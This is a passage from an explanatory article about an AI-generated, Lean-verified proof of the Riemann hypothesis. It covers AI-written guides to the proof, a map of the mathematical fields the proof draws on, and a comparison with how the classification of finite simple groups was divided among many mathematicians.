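The prose explanations are still incomplete. Rubinstein directed three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about primes and their powers, and works through the simplest case in full. But it reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims and doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can follow the argument from those claims to the hypothesis but would have to trust the Lean code for the claims themselves. McBurnett lists two later documents: Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states exactly which steps are still assumed without proof.

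AI wrote most of this material, and AI isn't yet a reliable teacher. Tao has called its record in explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. A guide by three AI systems could also contain mistakes that Lean would have rejected. But a reader puzzled by a sentence in the guide can look up the corresponding theorem in the code and see exactly what it states.

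Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to further number systems, though the extension so far assumes that three published theorems are correct. People and AI together therefore extended the proof before any person was known to have understood it, which reverses the usual order. Mathematicians once did the same with imaginary numbers.

### Dividing the work

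The proof is hard to grasp partly because it draws on so many subjects. The neuroscientist Tony Zador mapped it with Claude's help in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and found that the proof is spread over about 12 of them. When one step uses another, the two belong to different fields 29 per cent of the time. Both figures were higher than for the four other proofs on the map, which included Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Zador warns that the map is rough because a program sorted the steps largely by their file names.

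If the map is even approximately right, it is mildly good news. Zador notes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Specialists already understand each of the fields involved, so the obstacle would be how much mathematics a person must learn, rather than a new kind of mathematics. But few people know even three or four such fields well, and the new ideas may be in the connections between them.

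Mathematicians have divided a proof among themselves before. Each mathematician who worked on the classification of the finite simple groups wrote only part of it, and very few people ever understood the whole. The arrangement had two weaknesses. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the part on quasithin groups had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages. Meanwhile, many of the experts were retiring. Gorenstein and two colleagues had started to write a simpler version of the whole proof, partly because they feared that nobody would be left who could explain the original.

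Lean removes the first of these weaknesses. A specialist in one field can study one part of Alpöge's proof and treat the theorems from the other parts as settled, because the kernel has checked them and there can be no hidden gap like the one about quasithin groups. The second weakness remains, since a computer file doesn't preserve anyone's understanding. Also, twelve experts who each understood one part might be unable to explain why the parts fit together, unless at least one of them learned enough about the other parts to see the plan.

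Many mathematicians want to learn the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reported that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. The experts on quasi-Riemann needed about two weeks to work through a far shorter argument in their own field. Two years for this proof would be quick compared with the classification of finite simple groups.

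People can know for certain that a machine's proof is right, use it and build on it while hardly anyone understands it. The first two weeks don't show whether that understanding will come. Each of the thirteen claims in Rubinstein's guide may have a proof that fits in a lecture, or some of the proofs may still run to tens of thousands of lines after everyone has tried to shorten them. Even if mathematicians come to understand the whole proof, that would show only that people can understand a proof assembled from existing mathematics by an AI that learned the subject from human books.
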